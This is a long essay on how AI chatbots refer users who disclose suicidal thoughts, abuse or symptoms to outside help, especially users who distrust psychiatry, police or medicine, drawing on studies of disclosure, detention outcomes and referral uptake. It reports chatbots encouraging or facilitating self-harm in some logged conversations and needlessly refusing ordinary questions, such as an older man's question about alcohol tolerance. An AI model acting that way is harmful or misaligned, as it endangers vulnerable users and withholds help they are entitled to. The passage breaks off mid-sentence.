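# How AI Chatbots Should Suggest Outside Help to People Who Distrust Psychiatry, Police or Medicine

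## What a referral is and how it can go wrong

When someone tells an AI chatbot about suicidal thoughts, a violent partner or a new lump, the reply usually includes a referral, which is a suggestion to contact a person or service outside the conversation. The referral may be to a doctor, a domestic violence shelter, the police or a relative. For a suicidal user in the United States, it is most often to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which people can reach by call, text or chat. What the user does is called disclosure, which means telling someone things one might otherwise hide.

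Nepal, Heo and colleagues define referrals broadly in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). They count any recommendation to contact an outside person or service, as well as advice simply to be near another person. Even a passing remark that 988 is always there counts, but not a chatbot's statement that it is not a therapist, if made without directing the user to anyone else.

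### What chatbots do now, and why

By that measure, first replies hardly vary between companies. In September 2026 Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a statement of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day. The first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of the conversations. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, and 72.6% of first replies asked about the user's safety.

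*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 69 messages from real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases. That category includes both discouraging words and referrals, so at most 56.4% of cases included a referral. In 9.9% of cases, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm. I would not compare the 56.4% directly with the 99.7%, because they measure different things.

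The scripted tests used one blunt line in a fresh session, while the logs record long, unusual conversations held months earlier with other models. Still, the tests probably overstate how well the chatbots do. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tried ChatGPT's teen mode on more than a dozen test accounts and found that it did not reliably suggest crisis lines or professional help, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI replied that Common Sense Media's tests did not accurately reflect how its teen protections work.

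A chatbot should be able to refer users to other people because it cannot feel a lump, visit an apartment, prescribe a drug or sit with someone until morning. Human company also seems to protect people at risk. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 mental health experts, who regarded contact with another human being as essential in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) cites expert guidance that social connection is among the most important protections against suicide. The company lists emergency services, helplines, mental health professionals and trusted people as the help ChatGPT may suggest. Since January 2026, California law has also required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

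All of this supports human contact, but a referral may not lead to it. Ajmani and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that crisis hotlines reduce the immediate risk for people who call, but that few people call when they are shown a hotline without context. Nepal and colleagues similarly report that only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching online about suicide call. So a referral has to be judged partly by its uptake, meaning whether people use the suggested help, which can differ from whether they say they would. Nepal and colleagues note that programs encouraging people to seek help have improved attitudes without, on average, changing what people do.

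### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's latest estimate, published in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported. By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an interview with Adam Fry, who heads OpenAI's consumer products, relayed by IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). If the share has held, 1.8 million people a week now have such conversations with ChatGPT.

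Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has held. The company warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods and users changed. Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 150 in every 100,000 users are at risk, and a detector wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, several times the number of real cases. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many people. For the same reason, many crisis messages triggered by a detector will reach people who were in no danger.

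The estimate also leaves out many people who wish they were dead but have no plan, because it covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI has a broader measure that includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, but it is a share of messages (0.05%) and cannot be converted into a number of people. The post has no figures for users who disclose abuse or a worrying physical symptom.

### An invented example

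This example is about an invented 34-year-old woman in the United States. Four years ago, police came to her home for a welfare check, a visit to find out whether someone is safe, usually made because somebody else has raised a concern. They took her to a psychiatric ward without her consent, and staff kept her there without it. Being detained in this way is called involuntary hospitalization.

Now she tells a chatbot that she wishes she would not wake up. She adds that she has no plan and that she will never call a hotline again. She does not mention the police or the ward.

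The word "again" suggests that she has called a hotline before, but her message doesn't make clear what happened. The hotline may have sent the police. Crisis lines, including 988, sometimes send emergency responders without the person's consent, which is known as involuntary rescue. Or a neighbor may have called the police, and the hotline was just unhelpful.

One of the opening lines Nepal and colleagues used is almost the same as hers: "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up." They class it as passive ideation, the mildest of their three levels, and every chatbot they tested responded to such lines with a referral. But their simulated user had no age, history or circumstances, so the tests cannot show how the chatbots would have responded to her remark about hotlines.

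She might get a reply like this one, also invented: "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. You don't have to go through this alone. Please call or text 988 to reach a trained counselor, 24 hours a day. If you are in immediate danger, call 911 or go to the nearest emergency room."

In her case, that reply is a scripted referral, meaning one in standard wording that ignores what the user has said about their history or circumstances. Many people would find it decent, and some would call, but she has just ruled out hotlines and the reply sends her to one. She could conclude that her message made no difference. She could take "911" to mean police at the door, and the emergency room to mean a return to the ward. The line about not being alone, followed immediately by a phone number, might strike her as a polite way of getting rid of her.

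She might also wonder whether the chatbot has already reported her. On ChatGPT, that worry has a limited basis. Adults can name a trusted contact in advance. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff review the situation and may send that contact a short notice that includes none of the conversation. If a user has not set up the feature, it alerts nobody. She may well not know this. When a radio producer opened a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the app did not mention the feature.

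She has institutional distrust, which means she expects, from her own experience or her community's, that a service will harm, coerce or dismiss her. A chatbot could try barrier reduction, which means asking what keeps a person from using a service, in her case hotlines, and responding to that concern. It could also repeat the hotline number each time she refuses. Nepal and colleagues use "persistence" for how many times a person can refuse before a chatbot stops recommending outside help.

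### Three kinds of failure

The woman may ignore the referral and go on talking about her week. She has lost a chance of help, but she is no worse off than before the reply. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to know whether people called, texted or turned up. A chat log rarely contains that, and a user's promise to call is weak evidence that they did.

Or she may stop confiding in the chatbot. She closes the window or writes that she is fine, and the next time she feels like this she keeps it to herself. How much she loses depends on who else knows. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide after disclosing her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and hiding them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Her death is a reminder that disclosure to a chatbot does not keep a person safe. It also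 shows that some users reveal the danger only to a chatbot, so only a suggestion made there could lead them to another person.

Evidence for this failure has to come from comparing what users disclose after a referral with what similar users disclose after some other reply. Counting the conversations that end after a referral can't show it, because a user who stops replying may have given up on the chatbot or may be calling 988.

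The most serious risk is that she becomes less willing to seek any help. The reply confirms her suspicion that anyone she tells will hand her over to the same services, so she does not tell her doctor or her sister either. Researchers could not detect this from chat logs and would have to follow people outside the conversation. They would also need a comparison group, because people with stronger suicidal thoughts already tend to be less willing to seek help, a pattern called help negation. If chatbots refer the most distressed users most often, those users will look more averse to help than the rest even if the referrals had no effect.

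*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. It found that people with more acute conditions had a weaker preference for having the chatbot escalate to crisis services. Help negation would produce much the same result without any chatbot being involved, so it would be a mistake to take this as a sign that referrals had put the sickest users off.

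A referral "backfires" when it causes the second or third failure, meaning that the user confides less or becomes less willing to seek help than if the chatbot had made no referral. People often use the word when they mean only that nobody called, but a low call rate doesn't show that either failure occurred. Evidence of one failure isn't evidence of the other either, since a woman who gives up on the chatbot in irritation may still phone her sister that evening.

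## Why people distrust psychiatry, police and medicine, and what they then hide

The invented woman ruled out hotlines and gave no reason. When researchers ask real people why they keep quiet or stay away, many describe detention, forced medication or police at the door. Others worry that their parents will find out, or say that the last professional they saw didn't help. Research on psychiatry covers both the services people avoid and what they withhold from clinicians. Most studies of the police and general medicine measure only avoidance.

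### What patients keep from their clinicians

People who already see a mental health professional often hide suicidal thoughts from them. In *Non-disclosing youth*, McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the previous year. Some 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts, though 82% of the sample had told somebody. The most common reason, which 133 people gave, was a worry that the professional would not keep it confidential. Only 25 said they did not want to share again because a professional's response to an earlier disclosure had upset them.

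"Confidential" probably meant different things to different people. At least half the sample was 17 or younger, and many of them may have taken it to mean that their parents would not be told. The questionnaire did not list fear of hospitalization as an answer, but seven of the twenty people who wrote in something that would make them more likely to tell wanted an assurance that they would not be hospitalized. Some of the silence had little to do with fear. Sixty-one people had said nothing because the professional never asked, and 54% of the sample said that being asked would make them more likely to tell.

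People mention hospital more when they choose their own words. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (Roske, Ragnini and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 98 popular TikTok videos found through searches such as "lying to my therapist". Ninety gave a reason for hiding symptoms. In 31 of them, the reason was that honesty led to punishment, usually a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and nine creators said this had happened to them. In 28, the reason was other people's feelings, such as a fear of upsetting the therapist or disappointing a parent.

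Because the researchers searched for videos about lying and took the most-viewed results, these shares cannot show how common concealment is or what usually causes it. The videos had been viewed 73 million times, so many people who have never been near a locked ward have come across the claim through them that honesty leads to one. Nobody knows whether watching such videos makes people more guarded.

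Others keep quiet because they do not know what would happen if they spoke. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (Ghosh, Tack and colleagues, 2026) reports on online focus groups with 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Participants feared that a professional would report them to the authorities or hospitalize them. One student at a university outside her home state held back from her counselor because she did not know the local reporting laws. If someone had explained them, she might have decided whether to talk.

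Patients' trust in their provider and willingness to disclose can rise or fall after a psychiatric hospital stay. *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* (Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues, 2019) reports on 62 surveys of current and recent psychiatric inpatients in the Cleveland area. Nine people (15%) trusted their outpatient provider less after the hospitalization, and 21 (36%) trusted the provider more. Twenty people (36%) said they were now less likely to tell the provider about thoughts of harming themselves, and another 20 said they were more likely to.

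More than twice as many patients became guarded as lost trust, so some must have still trusted their psychiatrist while planning to say less. A user who speaks warmly of a therapist may likewise be hiding something from them, as Sophie Rottenberg's case showed, so a chatbot shouldn't assume that the therapist knows what the user has told it.

The Cleveland survey's sample is too small and selective to settle much. Only 18% of respondents had been hospitalized against their will, and most had an unusually good relationship with their provider. On the inpatient unit, 10 of 167 departing patients filled in the form. Aftab and colleagues suspect that satisfied patients were the most likely to answer and that the results are close to a best case. The survey also had no comparison group and relied on people's own sense of how they had changed. Earlier studies that Aftab and colleagues review had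 mixed results. One found that people with a history of involuntary hospitalization were more reluctant to seek outpatient treatment for fear of coercion, while others found that coercion made no difference to whether patients took their medication or used services afterward.

Interviews with people who have experienced coercion better explain why people stay silent, though they can't show how common that silence is. *Patients' experiences with coercive mental health treatment in Flexible Assertive Community Treatment* (2023), by Brekke, Clausen and colleagues, analyzes interviews with 24 patients of Norwegian community teams, which treat people with severe mental illness mostly outside the hospital. Seventeen had been hospitalized involuntarily, and the others described pressure or other coercion. The interviewers had not planned to ask about coercion, but these 24 of the 32 patients interviewed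 brought it up.

Several participants did not tell clinicians about psychotic symptoms because the clinicians could then force them to take medication. Some had agreed to treatment only to avoid having it forced on them, and several weren't sure whether their current treatment was voluntary. Some saw no point in objecting because clinicians took any resistance as further evidence of illness. One woman said she lost her ability to trust people after police came to her home without warning to take her to a hospital. She came to trust her new team, but only after a long time. Most participants thought the community teams treated them better than earlier services had.

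### Fear that people learn from others

Many people fear psychiatry before they have been treated. For *Ethnicity and power in the mental health system* (2021), Lawrence, McCombie and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Britain roughly ten years after their first episode of psychosis. Seventeen were Black Caribbean, 15 were white British and three were white but not British. Some of the Black Caribbean participants had dreaded the local psychiatric hospital before they went in because of what had happened to friends or relatives there. One woman had heard from her brother, who had worked with someone in mental health, about Black patients whom doctors had misdiagnosed and heavily drugged.

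The two groups also tended to reach the hospital in different ways. Two-thirds of the white British participants described going to an emergency clinic voluntarily, usually with a relative or friend. For Black Caribbean participants, the first contact often began when a neighbor or relative called the police. Two white participants had threatened family members with knives, and in both cases friends and family calmed things down themselves. A Black Caribbean man, whom Lawrence and colleagues call Charlie, described shouting at his mother after she hit him. She complained to the police, who took him to the hospital for the second time. He had managed his symptoms at home for the previous two years and had not known that a person could go in voluntarily.

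Samples of 17 and 15 interviews are too small to show how often any of this happens, although larger studies have found for decades that Black Caribbean people in Britain more often enter psychiatric care through the police and under compulsion. The interviews suggest how distrust could reinforce itself. Someone who has heard that the hospital is dangerous may put off going until there is an emergency and the police come. Relatives who watch this happen then have a new reason to stay away.

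The same cycle can begin without any difference of race. *The role of fear in mental health service users' experiences* (Sweeney, Gillard and colleagues, 2015) analyzed focus groups with 32 people in south London. Three-quarters were white, and they had used mental health services for an average of 16 years. The discussions were meant to cover continuity of care, but participants in every group brought up fear without prompting. One man wanted somebody to talk to in a crisis but stayed away from services in case they medicated him. Another participant had learned not to mention certain things to staff because they might affect how staff treated him.

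Some of the Londoners feared both that services would force unwanted treatment on them and that services would refuse them the help they wanted. One man told a doctor that he felt unwell and needed to come back into the hospital, and the doctor asked whether he thought it was a holiday camp. If a chatbot assured him that nobody would make him go in, it would not address his worry about being turned away.

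### Is the fear of detention warranted?

The effects of involuntary hospitalization are hard to measure because doctors detain the patients who worry them most, and those patients would probably do worse than the ones sent home even if the hospital helped them. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) gets around this problem by using the way emergency rooms assign cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A doctor who finishes one case takes the most urgent one waiting, so which doctor evaluates a patient is close to chance. Doctors at the lenient end hospitalize about 64% of the people they evaluate for detention, compared with about 93% at the strict end.

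As an invented example, suppose lenient doctors hospitalize 60 of every 100 patients and strict doctors hospitalize 90. Within three months, 1.5 of every 100 patients seen by lenient doctors die, compared with 1.8 of every 100 seen by strict doctors. If chance decides which doctor each patient sees, and doctors affect their patients only through the decision to hospitalize, then the 30 extra hospitalizations must account for the 0.3 extra deaths. Dividing 0.3 by 30 gives an average added risk of one percentage point for people hospitalized only because they saw a strict doctor.

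Emanuel and colleagues estimate that roughly 43% of people evaluated for involuntary hospitalization are judgment calls, meaning that some doctors would hospitalize them and others would not. Using 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 between 2014 and 2023, they found that hospitalization raised these patients' risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and their risk of being charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%.

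Hospitalization may do harm partly by disrupting people's lives. Of the people evaluated, 56% had held a job in the previous year. In cases that could have been decided either way, hospitalization reduced employment and earnings. It also led some people who had not recently used a homeless shelter to enter one. It did not measurably improve how well patients kept up with medication or outpatient care, so there was no gain there to offset the harm.

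These results apply to judgment calls, not to people whom every doctor would detain. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy write in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good. A summary in Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's research blog, gives the same limit to judgment calls. The results also do not cover voluntary patients, people with an earlier evaluation or anyone outside one county with a high hospitalization rate.

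The writer Freddie deBoer, who has been a psychiatric inpatient, considers the study unsound even within those limits. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, he objects that doctors may not be assigned at random, since a triage nurse or a doctor can quietly steer cases. He adds that doctors affect patients in ways other than detaining them, such as by giving advice or a good outpatient referral. And a doctor who is strict about suicidal talk may be lenient about aggression, in which case doctors can't be ranked on the single scale of strictness that the method needs.

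Emanuel and colleagues have partial answers. They left out repeat patients, minors and people over 64 because hospitals sometimes choose the doctor for these groups. Within a given hospital and shift, patients' recorded characteristics did not predict whether they got a strict doctor. A separate team treats patients on the ward. But nobody can test directly whether the emergency doctor influences a patient in some other way. For example, good advice might help someone who is sent home.

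DeBoer's objection that 48% of the hospitalized patients had a serious mental illness, against 29% of those released, is weaker. The study compares the patients of strict doctors with the patients of lenient ones, so this difference doesn't bias it the way it would bias a direct comparison of the two groups. He makes a good point about rare events. If 43% of the people evaluated were judgment calls, that is about 7,150 people. At the estimated rates, about 80 of them would have died within three months if doctors had hospitalized none of them, and about 150 if doctors had hospitalized them all. The difference is large, but it is based on few deaths, and researchers haven't yet repeated the study elsewhere.

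DeBoer also objects because he is confident that he would be dead if nobody had forced him into treatment. A man in the London focus groups said that detention after a suicide attempt had saved his life, although he saw little use for services outside emergencies. Some of the Norwegian patients hated being forced to take medication but were glad of what it had done for them. A few people in the British interviews said the ward had given them a rest from violence or chaos at home. These accounts are compatible with the Pennsylvania results, because detention could increase harm on average in borderline cases and still have rescued many people, especially those whom any doctor would have detained. Neither the patients who say detention saved them nor those who say it ruined them can know for certain what would have happened otherwise.

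So a frightened user may well be right. A chatbot that says a hospital is simply there to keep them safe is claiming more than anyone has shown for borderline cases. It would be just as wrong to tell a user that detention doubles the risk of death, because a chatbot can't know whether that user is a borderline case, and the study doesn't cover people who choose to be admitted.

### Police and the duty to report

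Fear of psychiatry is often also fear of the police. In Allegheny County, police take people to the emergency room for evaluation, and police officers had requested 22.5% of the evaluations that Emanuel and colleagues studied. Friends and family had requested almost half, so "talk to your sister" is not automatically a safe suggestion for someone afraid of being detained. These figures don't measure how often confiding in a relative leads to an evaluation, which is presumably rare.

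In the Cleveland survey, the 17 patients whom police had brought to the hospital were more likely than the others to say that they would now report thoughts of self-harm. The survey was small and tested many associations, so this could easily be a fluke, but it is still a reason not to assume that an encounter with the police has made somebody less willing to talk.

In 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, a Black man. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) compared the number of 911 calls after the local newspaper reported the beating with the number predicted from earlier patterns. It estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than expected, with the drop concentrated in Black neighborhoods.

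Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reran Desmond and colleagues' analysis of 911 calls in Milwaukee and found that the result depended on the last week of data, an extreme outlier. Without that week, the drop in calls was no longer statistically significant, and the raw counts were stable in the weeks around the story. Desmond and colleagues replied in the same journal and stood by their conclusion. If the result depends on one week, the Milwaukee calls are poor evidence that publicity about police violence stops people from calling 911. They are even weaker evidence about any one person, because they are counts for whole neighborhoods and most of the calls had nothing to do with a mental health crisis.

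Survivors of abuse often worry that a helper will be legally obliged to tell someone else. Mandatory reporting laws require certain professionals, such as teachers, doctors and social workers, to notify the police or child protection services when they learn of particular kinds of harm. The rules vary from state to state. Lippy and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed about 2,460 survivors who had contacted the National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had not asked someone for help because they feared that the person would have to report the abuse. Most of those whose helpers had made a report said that it had made their situation worse.

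Everyone in that survey had contacted a hotline, so it missed people who avoid every kind of service. It also couldn't compare similar survivors whose helpers did and didn't make a report, and helpers may report the most dangerous situations most often. The survey is much better evidence on why survivors keep quiet, because they were describing their own decisions. A mother who fears losing her children may not object to shelters or counselors. She may only want to know, before she gives any details, what the person she is talking to would have to do with that information.

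### Medicine

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated long after penicillin had become available. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), Alsan and Wanamaker tried to measure how the news, which came out in 1972, affected other Black men. They compared the change in older Black men's health and use of doctors after that year with the change in other groups, and checked whether the gap had widened more in places closer to Tuskegee.

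After the Tuskegee syphilis study was exposed in 1972, older Black men who lived nearer to Tuskegee saw doctors less often and died sooner. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the news reduced Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.5 years. They use distance from Tuskegee as a stand-in for how strongly the news affected people. If something else harmed older Black men in and around Alabama more than other groups in the 1970s, their estimate would wrongly include its effect.

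The evidence that Tuskegee explains distrust today is weak. Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005), in *The Legacy of Tuskegee and Trust in Medical Care*, surveyed 277 Black and 101 white adults in Baltimore. The Black respondents trusted medical care less, but people who knew about the syphilis study were no more distrustful than people who did not. Bajaj and Stanford (2021), in *Beyond Tuskegee*, argue that constant references to Tuskegee draw attention away from the racism Black patients meet in ordinary care now. News of the study could have frightened older men in 1972 without being the reason a woman in Baltimore distrusts doctors decades later. If she complains about last month's appointment, a chatbot should respond to that complaint rather than explain Tuskegee.

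The 2022 U.S. Transgender Survey, completed by more than 92,000 people aged 16 and over, also mainly concerns present-day treatment. *Early Insights* (James, Herman and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24% of respondents had not seen a doctor when they needed one in the past year because they feared mistreatment. Of those who had seen a health care provider, 48% reported at least one bad experience because they were transgender, ranging from being called by the wrong pronouns to being handled roughly or refused care. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for all transgender Americans. Still, the mistreatment people feared resembles what many respondents had experienced, and general reassurance that doctors are professionals would do little for someone a doctor had turned away.

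### Working out what a user means

A user who says "I'm not going to a doctor" or "don't tell me to call anyone" may have at least four different reasons. A service may have harmed them, it may have harmed people they know, they may be afraid of one particular consequence, or they may have tried the service and found it useless. A reply that suits one of these reasons can be a bad one for someone with a different reason.

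When a service has harmed the user, the chatbot should first take that seriously, without defending the service or demanding the whole story. It helps to find out which part caused the harm. One of the Norwegian patients was harmed by the police arriving unannounced, and several others by medication. Someone who dreads the police may still be willing to see a psychiatrist by appointment. The chatbot shouldn't suggest the same service again without acknowledging the harm, but it shouldn't rule the service out permanently, since some people return to services that once frightened them and are glad they did.

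A chatbot should respond differently when a user knows about harm through their community rather than from their own experience. The woman whose brother told her about Black patients had no bad admission of her own to describe at that point, so questions about her trauma would have made little sense. What she had heard was also more than a rumor to correct. A chatbot can accept that such things happen, say that it doesn't know how a particular hospital would treat her, and ask whether there is anyone she or her family already trusts. That person might also be willing to go with her, as relatives did for many of the white British patients.

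Fear of one specific consequence is often the easiest to address, because it depends on facts. The user may want to know whether a counselor has to report them, whether their parents will find out or how long a hospital can hold them. A chatbot should answer for the place where the user lives, or say that it doesn't know. In Pennsylvania, for instance, an emergency doctor alone can decide to hold someone for up to five days, while a 72-hour limit is common elsewhere. A chatbot should respond to fears about 988 in the same way.

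A chatbot that suggests outside help should also mention unwelcome facts, such as the risk of detention. Kaminskiy, Zisman-Ilani and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers and Enablers to Shared Decision Making in Psychiatric Medication Management*, interviewed 15 patients and 15 clinicians in a British community team. Patients felt more in control when somebody had explained their options and the side effects. Some psychiatrists admitted that they sometimes kept the discussion of side effects short, partly to avoid conflict and get the patient to agree. A chatbot might leave out the risk of detention for similar reasons, and a user who later discovers the omission will have one more reason to distrust the next suggestion.

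Some users hold back because earlier help did no good, not because they are afraid. In the Australian survey, 65 young people had kept quiet because they didn't think a professional could do anything about suicidal thoughts. One of the Americans in Ghosh and colleagues' focus groups had been told whenever she mentioned her mental health that she was making it up or wanted attention. Telling these people that a service is safe and confidential doesn't address their doubt. They need a reason to expect something different this time, so it is useful to learn what they tried and what was missing. People who quit over cost can sound similar. Another participant had stopped seeing a therapist because sessions would now cost about $150, though she had no complaint about the therapy.

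People often mean more than one of these things, like the Londoners who feared both force and refusal. The invented woman's message fits all four, so the chatbot should not assume that its guess about what she means is right.

A chatbot should be especially wary of guessing from a user's race or gender whether she distrusts medical care. In the Cleveland survey, 27% of Black respondents trusted their outpatient provider less after hospitalization, compared with none of the white respondents, but another 27% of Black respondents trusted their provider more. About three-quarters of the people in the transgender survey had not avoided a doctor out of fear in the past year. A chatbot that held back a referral because of a user's race or gender would often be keeping help from someone who wanted it.

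It is also a mistake to assume that everyone else is comfortable with these services. White patients in Britain also compared the ward to a prison, and some who had gone in voluntarily felt that relatives or doctors had pushed them into it. What a user has said about a service is far better evidence of how they feel about it than their name, dialect or neighborhood. If they have said nothing against it, the chatbot can suggest it as it normally would and pay attention to how they respond.

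## What happens to trust when a chatbot refers someone

No published study has tracked what people disclose after a chatbot refers them elsewhere. Researchers have asked people how such replies felt, and some people described feeling insulted, watched or deserted. These responses don't show that referrals backfire, because someone can resent a reply and still confide in that chatbot or in somebody else.

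### What users complain about

The most detailed complaints appear in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026). Tang, Qian and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot declines to engage with someone who wants mental health support. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 Americans, of whom 32 used chatbots for such support and 21 were mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Their definition of declining covered both flat replies such as "I can't help with that" and softer ones that redirected the conversation. Many of these replies ended by telling the person to seek professional help.

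Only 13 of the 32 users had received such a reply, so everyone surveyed also rated written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither harmful nor helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Together, the two groups expected the effect to be slightly harmful within the first few hours (3.49) and neutral over days or months (4.07).

I expected these averages to show more harm, because the scenarios came mostly from complaints. Tang and colleagues searched Reddit's mental health forums and the news for words such as "refuse", "reject" and "guardrails". They cut 2,791 results down to 18 cases and condensed those into seven scenarios. If users found even these replies only slightly harmful on average, replies in ordinary cases may do less harm. But the ratings varied widely, so some users must have found the replies clearly harmful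 and others clearly helpful.

The gap between users and professionals means little, because with so few people it could easily be chance, and the two groups rated different mixes of scenarios. The more hopeful long-term ratings are guesses about how someone else's hurt would change over time.

The accounts given in interviews were harsher. One man, aged 66 or older, had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt infantilized, because he already knew he could see one. He also became unsure what would happen to the information he had shared, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side.

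A woman who uses chatbots to help manage a disability objected to referrals to 988 in particular. She said calling when you don't need to can bring police to your door for a welfare check. When she contacted 988 in the past, the line checked her location, which she felt was an invasion of privacy. She also disliked generic suggestions to take a walk outside, which ignore what disabled people can do and can leave them more distressed.

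Other users reacted as if a friend had let them down. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT would no longer discuss something with him. Another felt betrayed when a chatbot wouldn't help him in an online conflict, even though he knew it was only software following a safety protocol. A woman who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance said the experience "hurts like institutional carelessness".

### The case for referring anyway

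The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. He wished he had listened earlier, without the anger. His first reaction would have been a poor guide to whether the referral was good. He also thought he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center that he can reach by bus. The man who had felt betrayed also came to see the reply as a machine's safety precaution, but he still felt that nobody could help him.

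Most of the professionals would still refer people. One argued that nobody can predict how a user in crisis will interpret what a chatbot says, so it is safest to defer to human professionals. Another said that a chatbot can't read a patient's mood the way a clinician sitting with them can. But they also saw risks in referring people. One said that a bare crisis number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them", and another that a hopeless person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

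The professionals have good reason to worry about what chatbots say in a crisis. Compared with other participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with suicidal thoughts in the past year described more chatbot behavior that made harm easier. This is a reason to include a referral, but it doesn't support using standard wording or ending the conversation once the user has the number.

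One professional in Tang and colleagues' study described having to escalate when clients expressed suicidal intent. These clients often felt betrayed and resolved to say nothing more, for fear of another call to the police. This is the study's clearest description of lost disclosure, but it concerns a person who acted on what a client said, and showing someone a phone number is much milder. A chatbot user could still react the same way if they can't tell the difference or believe the chatbot may already have alerted someone. The professional hoped to rebuild trust with clients over time and doubted that a chatbot could.

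### What people did after a crisis conversation

Ajmani and colleagues interviewed experts and collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. They recruited the adults in May and June 2025 through Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and asked each about the most memorable occasion and what they did next. They defined a crisis as any distress that overwhelmed the person's usual ability to cope. Events involving another person, such as a death, an affair or a family fight, triggered 40% of the crises. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts.

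People gave three main reasons for choosing a chatbot. A third feared that other people would judge them, 32% had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. One person was having problems with their boyfriend, who was their only support. Varadarajan and colleagues found that not wanting to burden others was the most common reason for turning to AI, and most of their participants were already receiving clinical care. So a user who avoids other people may be ashamed or trying to spare them, rather than afraid of coercion.

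After the conversation, 22% of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents used a coping skill the chatbot suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers took as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended one. One person grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to bed without calling.

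That zero is weak evidence. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. Few people call when shown a number anyway. Suppose 3% normally do. Even if chatbots had referred all 53 respondents, there would be a one in five chance that none called. Chatbots probably referred fewer people than that, which makes a zero more likely still.

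People also ignore referrals for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), one of the child safety experts who judged chatbot replies said that a child who doesn't realize a relationship is abusive wouldn't call a line with "national sexual assault" in its name, because the name implies violence. That child would miss a chance to get help but may trust the chatbot as much as before.

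About 20 of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents went on to a professional or a peer. One called a regular therapist in the morning and described the chatbot as a bridge to that call. This counts against the idea that talking to a chatbot, even when it makes referrals, usually discourages people from seeking human help. But the study had no comparison group, and these people might have sought help anyway. Respondents were recruited through a mental health charity, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. People whom a chatbot had discouraged from seeking help were less likely to be in the sample.

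### Resistance to pressure

A referral might reduce trust because people resist being told what to do. Psychologists call this reactance. When people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they get angry and may become more committed to their original choice. If a reluctant user reacts this way, repeating "please call 988" could make them more determined not to call.

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested this with chatbots, though not with referrals. They asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them in a randomly chosen style. The blunt version told them what they should and shouldn't do, and the polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. A third version made a disapproving remark, as if by accident, and then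 corrected itself.

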